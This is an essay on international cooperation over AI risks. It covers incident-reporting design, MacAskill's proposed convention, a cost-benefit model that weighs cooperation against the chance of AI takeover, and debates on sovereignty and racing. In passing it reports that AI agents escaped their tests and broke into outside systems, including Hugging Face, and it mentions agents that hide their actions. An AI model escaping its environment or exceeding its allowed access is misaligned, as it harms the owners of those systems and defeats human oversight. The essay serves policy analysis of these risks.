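- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for models, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.

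Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Bengio also called for licensing the most advanced AI. Licensing would restrict companies far more than the other proposals.

The ban Amodei suggested would add little by itself, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any means. The tests and verification would add more. Company leaders have an interest in standards that also bind their competitors, but their support for incident reporting is more credible because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently broken into outside systems, and both companies would have been among the first to report.

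### MacAskill's one-month convention

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests scheduling a much larger negotiation in advance. In a note for the research organisation Forethought, he considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological progress so much that governments face many new problems within months or years. A panel of experts would decide when the explosion had begun, using AI test scores, investment and economic data.

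The United States would promise beforehand that, at that point, it would pause its most advanced AI development for one month and hold a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects such as new weapons, resources in space, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects the United States would probably still have the final say.

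The note answers several objections. The leading country may not want to stop, but MacAskill thinks that a pause would make rivals less likely to steal its models or attack it, and that political leaders may fear what the explosion would do to their own power. Another objection is that the United States might later become strong enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might keep them anyway, or that further AI development could take place in an international project, which would make the treaties easier to enforce. The plan fails if the explosion takes only days, or if the leader is less than a month ahead.

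A month is very little time to reach an international agreement. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments took five months to agree on a treaty about notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and that was unusually fast. MacAskill hopes that AI would help the delegates work faster and that they could extend the convention if needed.

One reader of the note objected that governments might wait for an intelligence explosion that never comes and neglect dangers that build up gradually. This objection is serious for harms short of superintelligence, because governments already have reason to screen DNA orders and report accidents. MacAskill says the plan should not replace earlier agreements, and he calls regulating these issues now the most compelling alternative. Governments should regulate these issues first, and could still plan the convention for problems nobody can foresee.

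### Matching the form to the problem

For each of five problems, the table lists a suitable form of agreement, the countries that would have to take part, and a way to check that they comply.

| Problem | Form | Who has to join | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images and recordings | Common provenance standard | Countries with the main platforms, camera makers and AI developers | Test whether each system can read the others' marks |
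| Cyberattacks by people or escaped agents | Incident reporting | Countries with leading developers, then as many others as possible | Compare reports from developers and victims |
| Dangerous DNA orders | Shared minimum rules | Every country that sells synthetic DNA or the machines that make it | Place disguised test orders |
| Profits that escape tax | Minimum tax | Most countries where large companies have their headquarters | Compare a company's accounts in different countries |
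| Military accidents | Hotlines and advance notice | The rival states | Hold regular drills |

Provenance standards and hotlines need the least enforcement, and a minimum tax can work even if some countries don't join. DNA screening needs the widest participation among sellers, but compliance is easy to check. If 1 in 20 companies shipped dangerous orders without asking questions, inspectors who sent test orders to 60 randomly chosen companies would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

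Each of these agreements can proceed without the others. If the United States and China fell out over taxes, their officers could still answer the hotline. A framework convention might eventually connect the agreements and help poorer countries join them, but countries should not wait for one before starting.

### How an incident reporting system could work

An incident should be defined by what happened rather than by what a developer intended, because people can argue about intent for months. The definition could cover any event in which an AI system enters someone else's computers without permission, disrupts an essential service, or gives serious help to a person trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. It should also include near misses, such as an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage, because these can reveal the same faults with less harm.

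When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they took about 17,600 actions over five days, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Stanciuc cites. This would count as one incident because the actions were all part of a single escape. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests. Those would count separately, but the reports should indicate whether they had a common cause.

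The developer would have to tell its national authority within two days of noticing an incident, even if it didn't yet know the cause. Victims and cloud companies should report too, because the developer may not notice the incident or may prefer to keep quiet. People will report more if they don't expect punishment for an honest mistake. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report promptly. AI companies could get similar protection from fines, but victims should still be able to sue them.

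The authority would warn the affected countries at once, send a short alert to all other members, and publish a summary once the danger had passed. When an OpenAI agent accessed Australian health statistics, for example, the American authority would have had to tell Australia's as soon as it knew.

These warnings should describe what the agent did and how others can recognise it, but they need not reveal how a company trained its model. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, which are detailed records of what an agent did. Investigators need these records, but the records can contain passwords and working methods of attack. A small international team could examine them on the company's premises and share only its findings. News of an unpatched flaw should go to the software's maker before it goes to other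 governments, whose spies might use it.

Members should agree in advance on what triggers joint action:

- If an incident affects more than one country, their authorities hold a call within hours.
- If the agent is still active, the developer's government orders the company to stop it and preserve the records, and other governments ask cloud companies to cut it off.
- If models from several companies show the same fault, the national testing institutes examine it together.

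If the agents acted at a steady rate, noticing and stopping the Hugging Face attack after one day would have prevented about 14,000 of the 17,600 actions.

An incident-reporting system would fail if companies or governments kept incidents secret. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident only after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. An AI agent that copies a database may leave no trace that another country could detect.

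Separate reports from developers and victims would help show how many incidents go unreported. Suppose developers report 40 incidents and victims report 30, with 20 appearing on both lists. The developers have reported two-thirds of the incidents that victims reported. If they report the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 60. The two lists together contain 50, so about 10 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because incidents that are hard for victims to notice may also be hard for developers to notice.

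Too many reports could also make the hotline fail. If 30 countries each sent two alerts a day, officials would receive 420 a week and might overlook an important one. Minor incidents should therefore go into a database without an alert. Some incidents would have no developer to report them, because anyone can run an open-weight model anonymously. Governments would also probably exempt their own armed forces and spy agencies, so if a military hacking agent escaped, other countries would depend on its owner choosing to use the hotline.

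## Is cooperation worth its cost if the risk of AI takeover is low?

Forms of cooperation that impose little burden, such as incident reporting and DNA screening, are probably worthwhile even if AI never tries to take over. Strict limits on AI development are much harder to justify without a real chance of takeover, because they impose a far greater burden and most of the other harms have less burdensome remedies.

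### The calculation

Cooperation is worth its cost if

rL + spT > C

where:

- L is the expected loss from harms other than takeover that national action cannot prevent.
- r is the share of that loss that cooperation removes.
- p is the chance of an AI takeover.
- T is the loss a takeover would cause.
- s is the share of the takeover risk that cooperation removes.
- C is the full cost of cooperating, including delays, lost freedom and exposed secrets.

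Suppose the loss from AI risks other than takeover (L) is 400, in any unit, and cooperation removes a tenth of it. The benefit is then 40 even if takeover is impossible, so a measure that costs 25 is worthwhile and one that costs 60 is not. Suppose also that a takeover would cause a loss of 10,000, and that cooperation reduces its probability (p) by a tenth. Each percentage point of p then adds 10 to the benefit, so the measure that costs 60 becomes worthwhile once p is above 2%.

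| Chance of takeover | Benefit of cooperation | Net gain if it costs 25 | Net gain if it costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 15 | −20 |
| 1% | 50 | 25 | −10 |
| 2% | 60 | 35 | 0 |
| 5% | 90 | 65 | 30 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of the quantities. A low takeover risk supports low-cost measures more readily than costly limits. How low the risk must be before costly limits stop being worthwhile depends on T. Someone who counts the future generations that a takeover might prevent could put T at 1,000,000, and would then accept the cost of 60 at a takeover risk of 0.02%. So two people who agree that takeover is very unlikely can still disagree about strict limits.

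Even a low-cost measure is worthwhile only if it is likely enough to work. If governments have only an even chance of keeping an agreement that would remove 10% of L, the expected benefit is 5% of L, or 20, which is less than the cost of 25.

A strict limit should be compared with the cheap measure rather than with doing nothing. Suppose the limit costs 60 and removes 17% of L, for a benefit of 68. Its benefit exceeds its cost by 8 even with no takeover risk. But the cheap measure already provides 40 of that benefit at a cost of 25, so choosing the strict limit instead adds 28 in benefit and 35 in cost.

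*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The case for this halt depends on the risk of AI takeover. The paper accepts that humanity could probably survive the catastrophes people might cause with AI, and describes a halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". A halt would reduce other dangers too, but it would also mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information. A government that put the risk of takeover near zero would have little reason to accept these drawbacks.

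Better technology could make limits cheaper to verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip and prove to outsiders how the chip's owner had used it. Two rival blocs that distrusted each other could each make their own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable even if this duplication raised the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%. But cheaper verification wouldn't reduce the largest downside of a strict limit, which is the loss of whatever good the forbidden AI would have done.

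### Two reasons to think takeover unlikely

Someone may put p near zero because they expect AI to become extremely powerful but think developers will learn to control it. L could then be enormous, because whoever controls the AI could use it to build new weapons or seize power. Someone else may do so because they expect AI to remain a tool that changes society slowly. L is then closer to the harm other technologies have done, and countries have more time to build their own defences.

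Most arguments for cooperating even if the risk of takeover is low assume that AI will be powerful and controllable, while many arguments against it assume that AI will change society slowly. This explains why people who dismiss the risk of takeover can disagree sharply about other questions about AI.

### Dangers that remain if people control AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that not everything depends on whether AI does what its makers intend. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold and models become about 10 times as efficient. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years if these trends last until AI contributes as much to research as people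 do.

If events sped up, governments would have far less time for each decision. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse list problems that could arrive together, including new weapons, AI-assisted coups, surveillance that keeps regimes in power indefinitely, and a rush to claim resources in space.

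MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people could ask very capable, obedient AI to solve some of these problems, such as finding new medicines, but they give three reasons not to wait for it to solve the rest. First, a small group could use AI to seize power before AI is good enough to help everyone else stop them. Second, treaties and institutions take years to set up, however good the AI's advice. Third, some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed share of power to a gamble on all of it, but a country that had already won would have no reason to share.

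They also think much of the preparation is like home insurance, in that little is lost if the intelligence explosion never comes. This is true of training officials or planning a negotiation, but less true of a binding treaty, which could commit countries to bad rules for decades if the forecast is wrong. Many of their proposals, such as letting civil servants use the best AI models, don't require other countries' cooperation.

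Adam Jones, of the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, also argues that dangers would remain even if researchers found a way to make AI follow its makers' intentions. Companies in a race may skip the steps needed to make their AI do so. Whoever controls the AI may dominate everyone else. And if AI does nearly all the work, people may lose the bargaining power their labour gives them. Governments might respond by paying everyone a basic income, but Jones doubts that the United States would pay one to the citizens of Russia or China.

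These are good reasons to think that the loss (L) is large, but they don't show that cooperation would remove a large share of it (r). Removing 1% of a loss of 4,000 is worth the same as removing 10% of a loss of 400. A country's own laws have to provide most of the protection against a coup or mass unemployment. Of the problems Jones describes, the race is the clearest case for an international agreement, because a careful company or country can't end it alone.

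### Can competition erode values even when AI is safe?

Allan Dafoe, who helped develop the idea of structural risk, argues that races threaten more than safety. When rivals compete hard, they are tempted to sacrifice anything that slows them down, including privacy, equality or a role for people in important decisions. Perfectly obedient AI could make this worse by giving rivals more ways to trade these for power.

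For example, suppose two rival countries have equally good AI, and each could gain an advantage by letting it run their courts and ministries without human review. Neither wants this, but each may do it in case the other does. The temptation is strongest when their AI is similarly good, because giving up a little human review could then decide who leads. If one country is far ahead, neither gains much by giving it up. The United States and China are only months apart in AI, so the pressure on both could be strong.

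Critics reply that competition often promotes what people value. Car makers advertise safety because buyers will pay for it, and governments that faced no competition have caused much of the loss of privacy. The critics think the real problem is harm to outsiders, which competitors have no reason to consider. Dafoe answers that competitors can waste resources even when nobody else suffers, because whatever raises one side's chance of winning lowers the other's.

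Both sides are partly right. Competition protects a value when customers or voters can reward it, and tends to erode it when only victory counts. War and espionage are therefore the most worrying cases. But an agreement needs to protect something more specific than "human values", such as a requirement for human judgment before an attack.

### Would resilience do more?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argued that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology in this sense. They prefer to make society more resilient to harm from any source.

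*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a government determined to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading would have to restrict open models, license new releases and keep tightening its rules as the technology improved. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main methods for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

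They also point out that governments have overreacted to new technology before. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. For years, anyone has been able to download free tools that find software flaws much faster than people can. Defenders gained because they could use the same tools as attackers and had better access to their own systems.

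Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with supporters of modest cooperation less than it sounds. They favour screening DNA orders and think testing models before release could give defenders useful time. DNA screening protects people much better if every country that sells DNA requires it. Resilience often depends on other countries in this way. A French hospital can keep backups, but it can't repair American software, and no country can detect an outbreak where nobody is testing.

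The comparison with uranium also omits the fact that a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Governments could therefore make it harder to train the largest models, though this would probably only delay their development.

In November 2026, the two stated their position more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. For instance, AI might speed up the search for new drugs, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials unless governments made the trials faster. They call for serious reform of institutions and describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks. They object to making slower AI progress the main safeguard, though they accept that slowing change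 can provide valuable time.

Slow social change gives less protection against misuse than against unemployment. A company has to reorganise its work before AI can replace many employees, but a hacker can use a new model on the day of its release. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise this, so they base their argument about misuse on the balance between attackers and defenders instead.

Resilience can make some cooperation unnecessary. If national defences cut L from 400 to 200, an agreement that removes 10% of L is worth 20 instead of 40, which no longer covers a cost of 25. But resilience can also make cooperation more effective. A warning about a hacking agent is much more useful to a power company that knows how to disconnect its systems than to one that doesn't.

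Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments neglect resilience, even though it is less intrusive, because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president, by contrast, can restrict an AI company by order. A treaty would not remove this difficulty, since a government that promised other countries to screen DNA orders would still have to pass the law and pay the inspectors.

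### The sovereignty objection

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). He compared people who warn about AI to those who warn about climate change. He also said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", but promised to watch it closely (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

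There are serious arguments against giving an international agency authority over AI. Voters can't remove such an agency if it regulates badly, as they can a national government. Other countries may want rules that Americans reject, for example on speech. A global authority could also last a very long time if no rival existed to challenge it. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who support much more international preparation than Trump does, list the rules of a world government among the things that advanced AI might make nearly permanent.

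This argument applies most strongly to a body that could make new rules for countries without their consent, and much less to an agreement in which governments accept a few specific duties and can leave. The United States, for example, left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Trump's government agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents days after the speech, so it evidently does not regard every agreement as a threat to sovereignty.

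Refusing to cooperate can also reduce a country's control over its own affairs. A government isn't free in any useful sense if no one tells it that a foreign AI agent is in its health database. Small countries lose the most control, because they can't pressure foreign companies on their own. The United States loses less, which may be one reason its president finds the objection more persuasive than many other leaders do.

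### Would rules entrench the leading companies?

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to ask the UN for nearly the opposite of what Trump wanted. Critics can reasonably suspect a company that asks for regulation, because the same rule can burden its smaller competitors more. If safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 40% for one with $50 million. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that early leaders in AI could use their temporary influence over national and international rules to make their power last.

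Rules that apply only to the most advanced models avoid part of this problem, since few small companies build them, but a growing competitor would still face the full cost just as it began to challenge the leaders. Governments could pay for new entrants' tests or publish test methods that anyone can use. A limited number of licences or a single joint laboratory poses the greatest danger, because either could keep competitors out entirely. A duty to report break-ins would hardly affect who can compete.

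The leading companies may become entrenched even without rules. At the same UN meeting, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries". The French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted countries to be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on a few private companies. Shared testing would help them do that if the companies didn't write the tests.

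### The value of winning the race

If AI becomes powerful and its owners can control it, the country that builds it first may gain an enormous advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before rejecting it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as good as the most capable people at every kind of mental work. Supporters of a race think AGI could let one country dominate all others, and they fear that an authoritarian state would use it to spread repression. They also argue that faster progress would bring cures and wealth sooner, and that researchers need more capable AI to learn how to control it.

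On this view, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view with the payoffs in the middle column of the table below. They object that racing also creates dangers for the winner. Suppose these dangers lower both countries' payoffs by 2 whenever at least one of them races. The last column shows the resulting payoffs.

| What the countries do | Payoff to one country if racing creates no danger | Payoff if racing costs both countries 2 |
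|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 2 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | −2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |

With the added dangers, a country does better by holding back if its rival does too, but should still race if the rival races. It should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. The main obstacle is then distrust, which inspections and regular contact can reduce. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that Katzke and Futerman describe a race to superintelligence as this kind of trust dilemma, but predicts that agreement on AI will be harder to reach than past arms control agreements were.

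The result depends on whether the expected harm from racing is large enough. In this example, a country would still race against a cautious rival if that harm were below 1. Someone who thinks takeover unlikely will put the harm lower, but not necessarily at zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five sources of catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Only one is a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's. The others include a government misusing AI that obeys it and a frightened rival attacking before the leading country finishes building its AI.

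The benefit of winning an AI race may also be smaller than its supporters think. If AI does not let one country dominate the rest, a country that comes second can catch up, much as countries adopted electricity at different times. It is therefore hard to argue both that AI will change society slowly and that coming second would be a disaster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI could create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be better than an 80% chance of all of it. Suppose a country has to quadruple its resources to double the value it gets from them. If all the wealth is worth 1 to that country, a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89, and the gamble is worth 0.80. This argument is persuasive if governments want resources for their people, but less so if they want power over each other, because a rival's gain then counts as a loss. The leading country would also need a way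 to prove in advance that it would share.

A country can compete to build the best AI and still cooperate in modest ways, such as reporting accidents and screening DNA orders. RAND, an American research organisation, describes AI competition as five related races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country that loses less to accidents and misuse keeps more of the benefits of its technology. The value of winning is therefore a poor reason to refuse a hotline, even though it is a good reason to refuse a one-sided halt.

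### Are the lesser problems a distraction?

People who think takeover is very likely have the opposite complaint. They argue that no one has shown that superintelligence can be controlled, and that if people lose control of it, agreements about jobs or elections won't matter. They also argue that many of the other problems would never arise if governments stopped anyone from building superintelligence. They therefore consider diplomacy on lesser harms a waste of time.

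This is right about priorities if p, the chance of takeover, is high. Someone who puts that chance at 50% should value preventing takeover 25 times as much as someone who puts it at 2%. They should also value preventing later harms about half as much, because those harms can happen only if people stay in control. With the earlier numbers, a 50% chance would make cooperation worth 500 for the takeover risk it removed and only 20 for the later harms it prevented. A measure that cost 25 and did nothing about takeover would no longer be worthwhile.

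Moorhouse replied to a critic that even a risk that would ruin everything need not take up all the effort. It also matters how likely the risk is and how much the effort would help. If more money would no longer reduce the takeover risk by much, the next million may do more good in disease surveillance.

Many useful measures reduce both the risk of takeover and the risks from human carelessness or misuse. Incident reports can reveal an agent that hides its actions, whether its owner is careless or the agent is pursuing aims of its own. Stronger computer security makes it harder for criminals to steal a model and for a model to copy itself elsewhere. Someone worried about takeover has good reason to support these measures first, even while asking for more.

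The two aims sometimes conflict. Putting all advanced AI development into one international project could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also give whoever ran the project extraordinary power. That risk might be worth taking if the probability of takeover is high, but if it is low, the project could easily create a bigger danger than the one it removed. Governments therefore need some view of how likely takeover is before they can use the distraction argument to decide what to do.

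### Do rivals agree most easily on the deadliest risks?

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that very different governments worry about the same four risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that its operators can't reliably control. In May, for example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

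If rivals cooperate only when a danger threatens all of them at once, cooperation on jobs or speech will be harder. A government that fears an engineered virus may still welcome cheap labour from AI or want to censor its critics. A low takeover risk might make agreement easier by lowering the stakes, but lower stakes also give governments less reason to compromise.

The case for cooperation doesn't depend only on the probability of takeover, because most of the deadliest risks don't involve it. Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation all involve people using AI to do harm. The commentary calls the fourth danger, uncontrollable AI, the most debated and the hardest to define. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree on misuse than on takeover.

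Countries also agree less deeply than the list suggests. Most of the evidence is laws and policies that they adopted separately. Governments that all fear manipulation can still disagree about what counts as manipulation, since one may see propaganda where another sees public information. Before the General Assembly's September meeting, leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. Roytburg reported that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

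The total L doesn't show these differences between harms. Suppose weapons and cyberattacks account for 200 of the 400, and cooperation could remove 18% of that, or 36. Jobs and speech account for the other 200, but cooperation could remove only 2% of that, or 4. Cooperation would still remove 40 in total, or 10% of L. But adding jobs and speech to the agreement is worthwhile only if it costs less than 4, and a long argument about censorship could easily cost more.

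The difficulty of international cooperation matters less for AI risks to jobs and speech, because countries can do most of what is needed alone, apart from taxing profits that move abroad.

### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

A small agreement may have value beyond the harm it directly prevents. GCSP argues that states almost never begin with comprehensive rules for a new technology. In civil aviation and nuclear safety, they started with practical measures and built on them. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly recommends "progressively stronger, achievable milestones". When officials report small accidents to each other, each side learns whether the other keeps its word before risking anything important.

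Suppose a small agreement costs 5 and prevents harm worth 3, so it isn't worthwhile on its own. If it also raises the chance of a later agreement worth 50 from 10% to 20%, it adds 5 in expected benefit, and the total of 8 exceeds its cost. For someone unsure about takeover, the small agreement also keeps open the option of stricter limits if evidence of the risk grows.

The history of nuclear testing offers some support. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them fairly easily. Five years later they agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1972 the two superpowers first limited their long-range missiles. But they went on testing underground for decades, and a 1996 treaty to ban all tests has still not taken effect. The partial ban removed the radioactive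 fallout that had most alarmed the public, which may have reduced the pressure for a complete ban.

A first agreement meant to lead to further ones can therefore end up being the last. Governments can reduce that risk by including the next step and a review date in the first agreement. The United States and China could, for instance, agree to review their incident channel after a year and publish how many alerts each side sent and how quickly the other answered. If neither had sent any alerts despite known accidents, they would have little reason to trust each other with a more demanding agreement.
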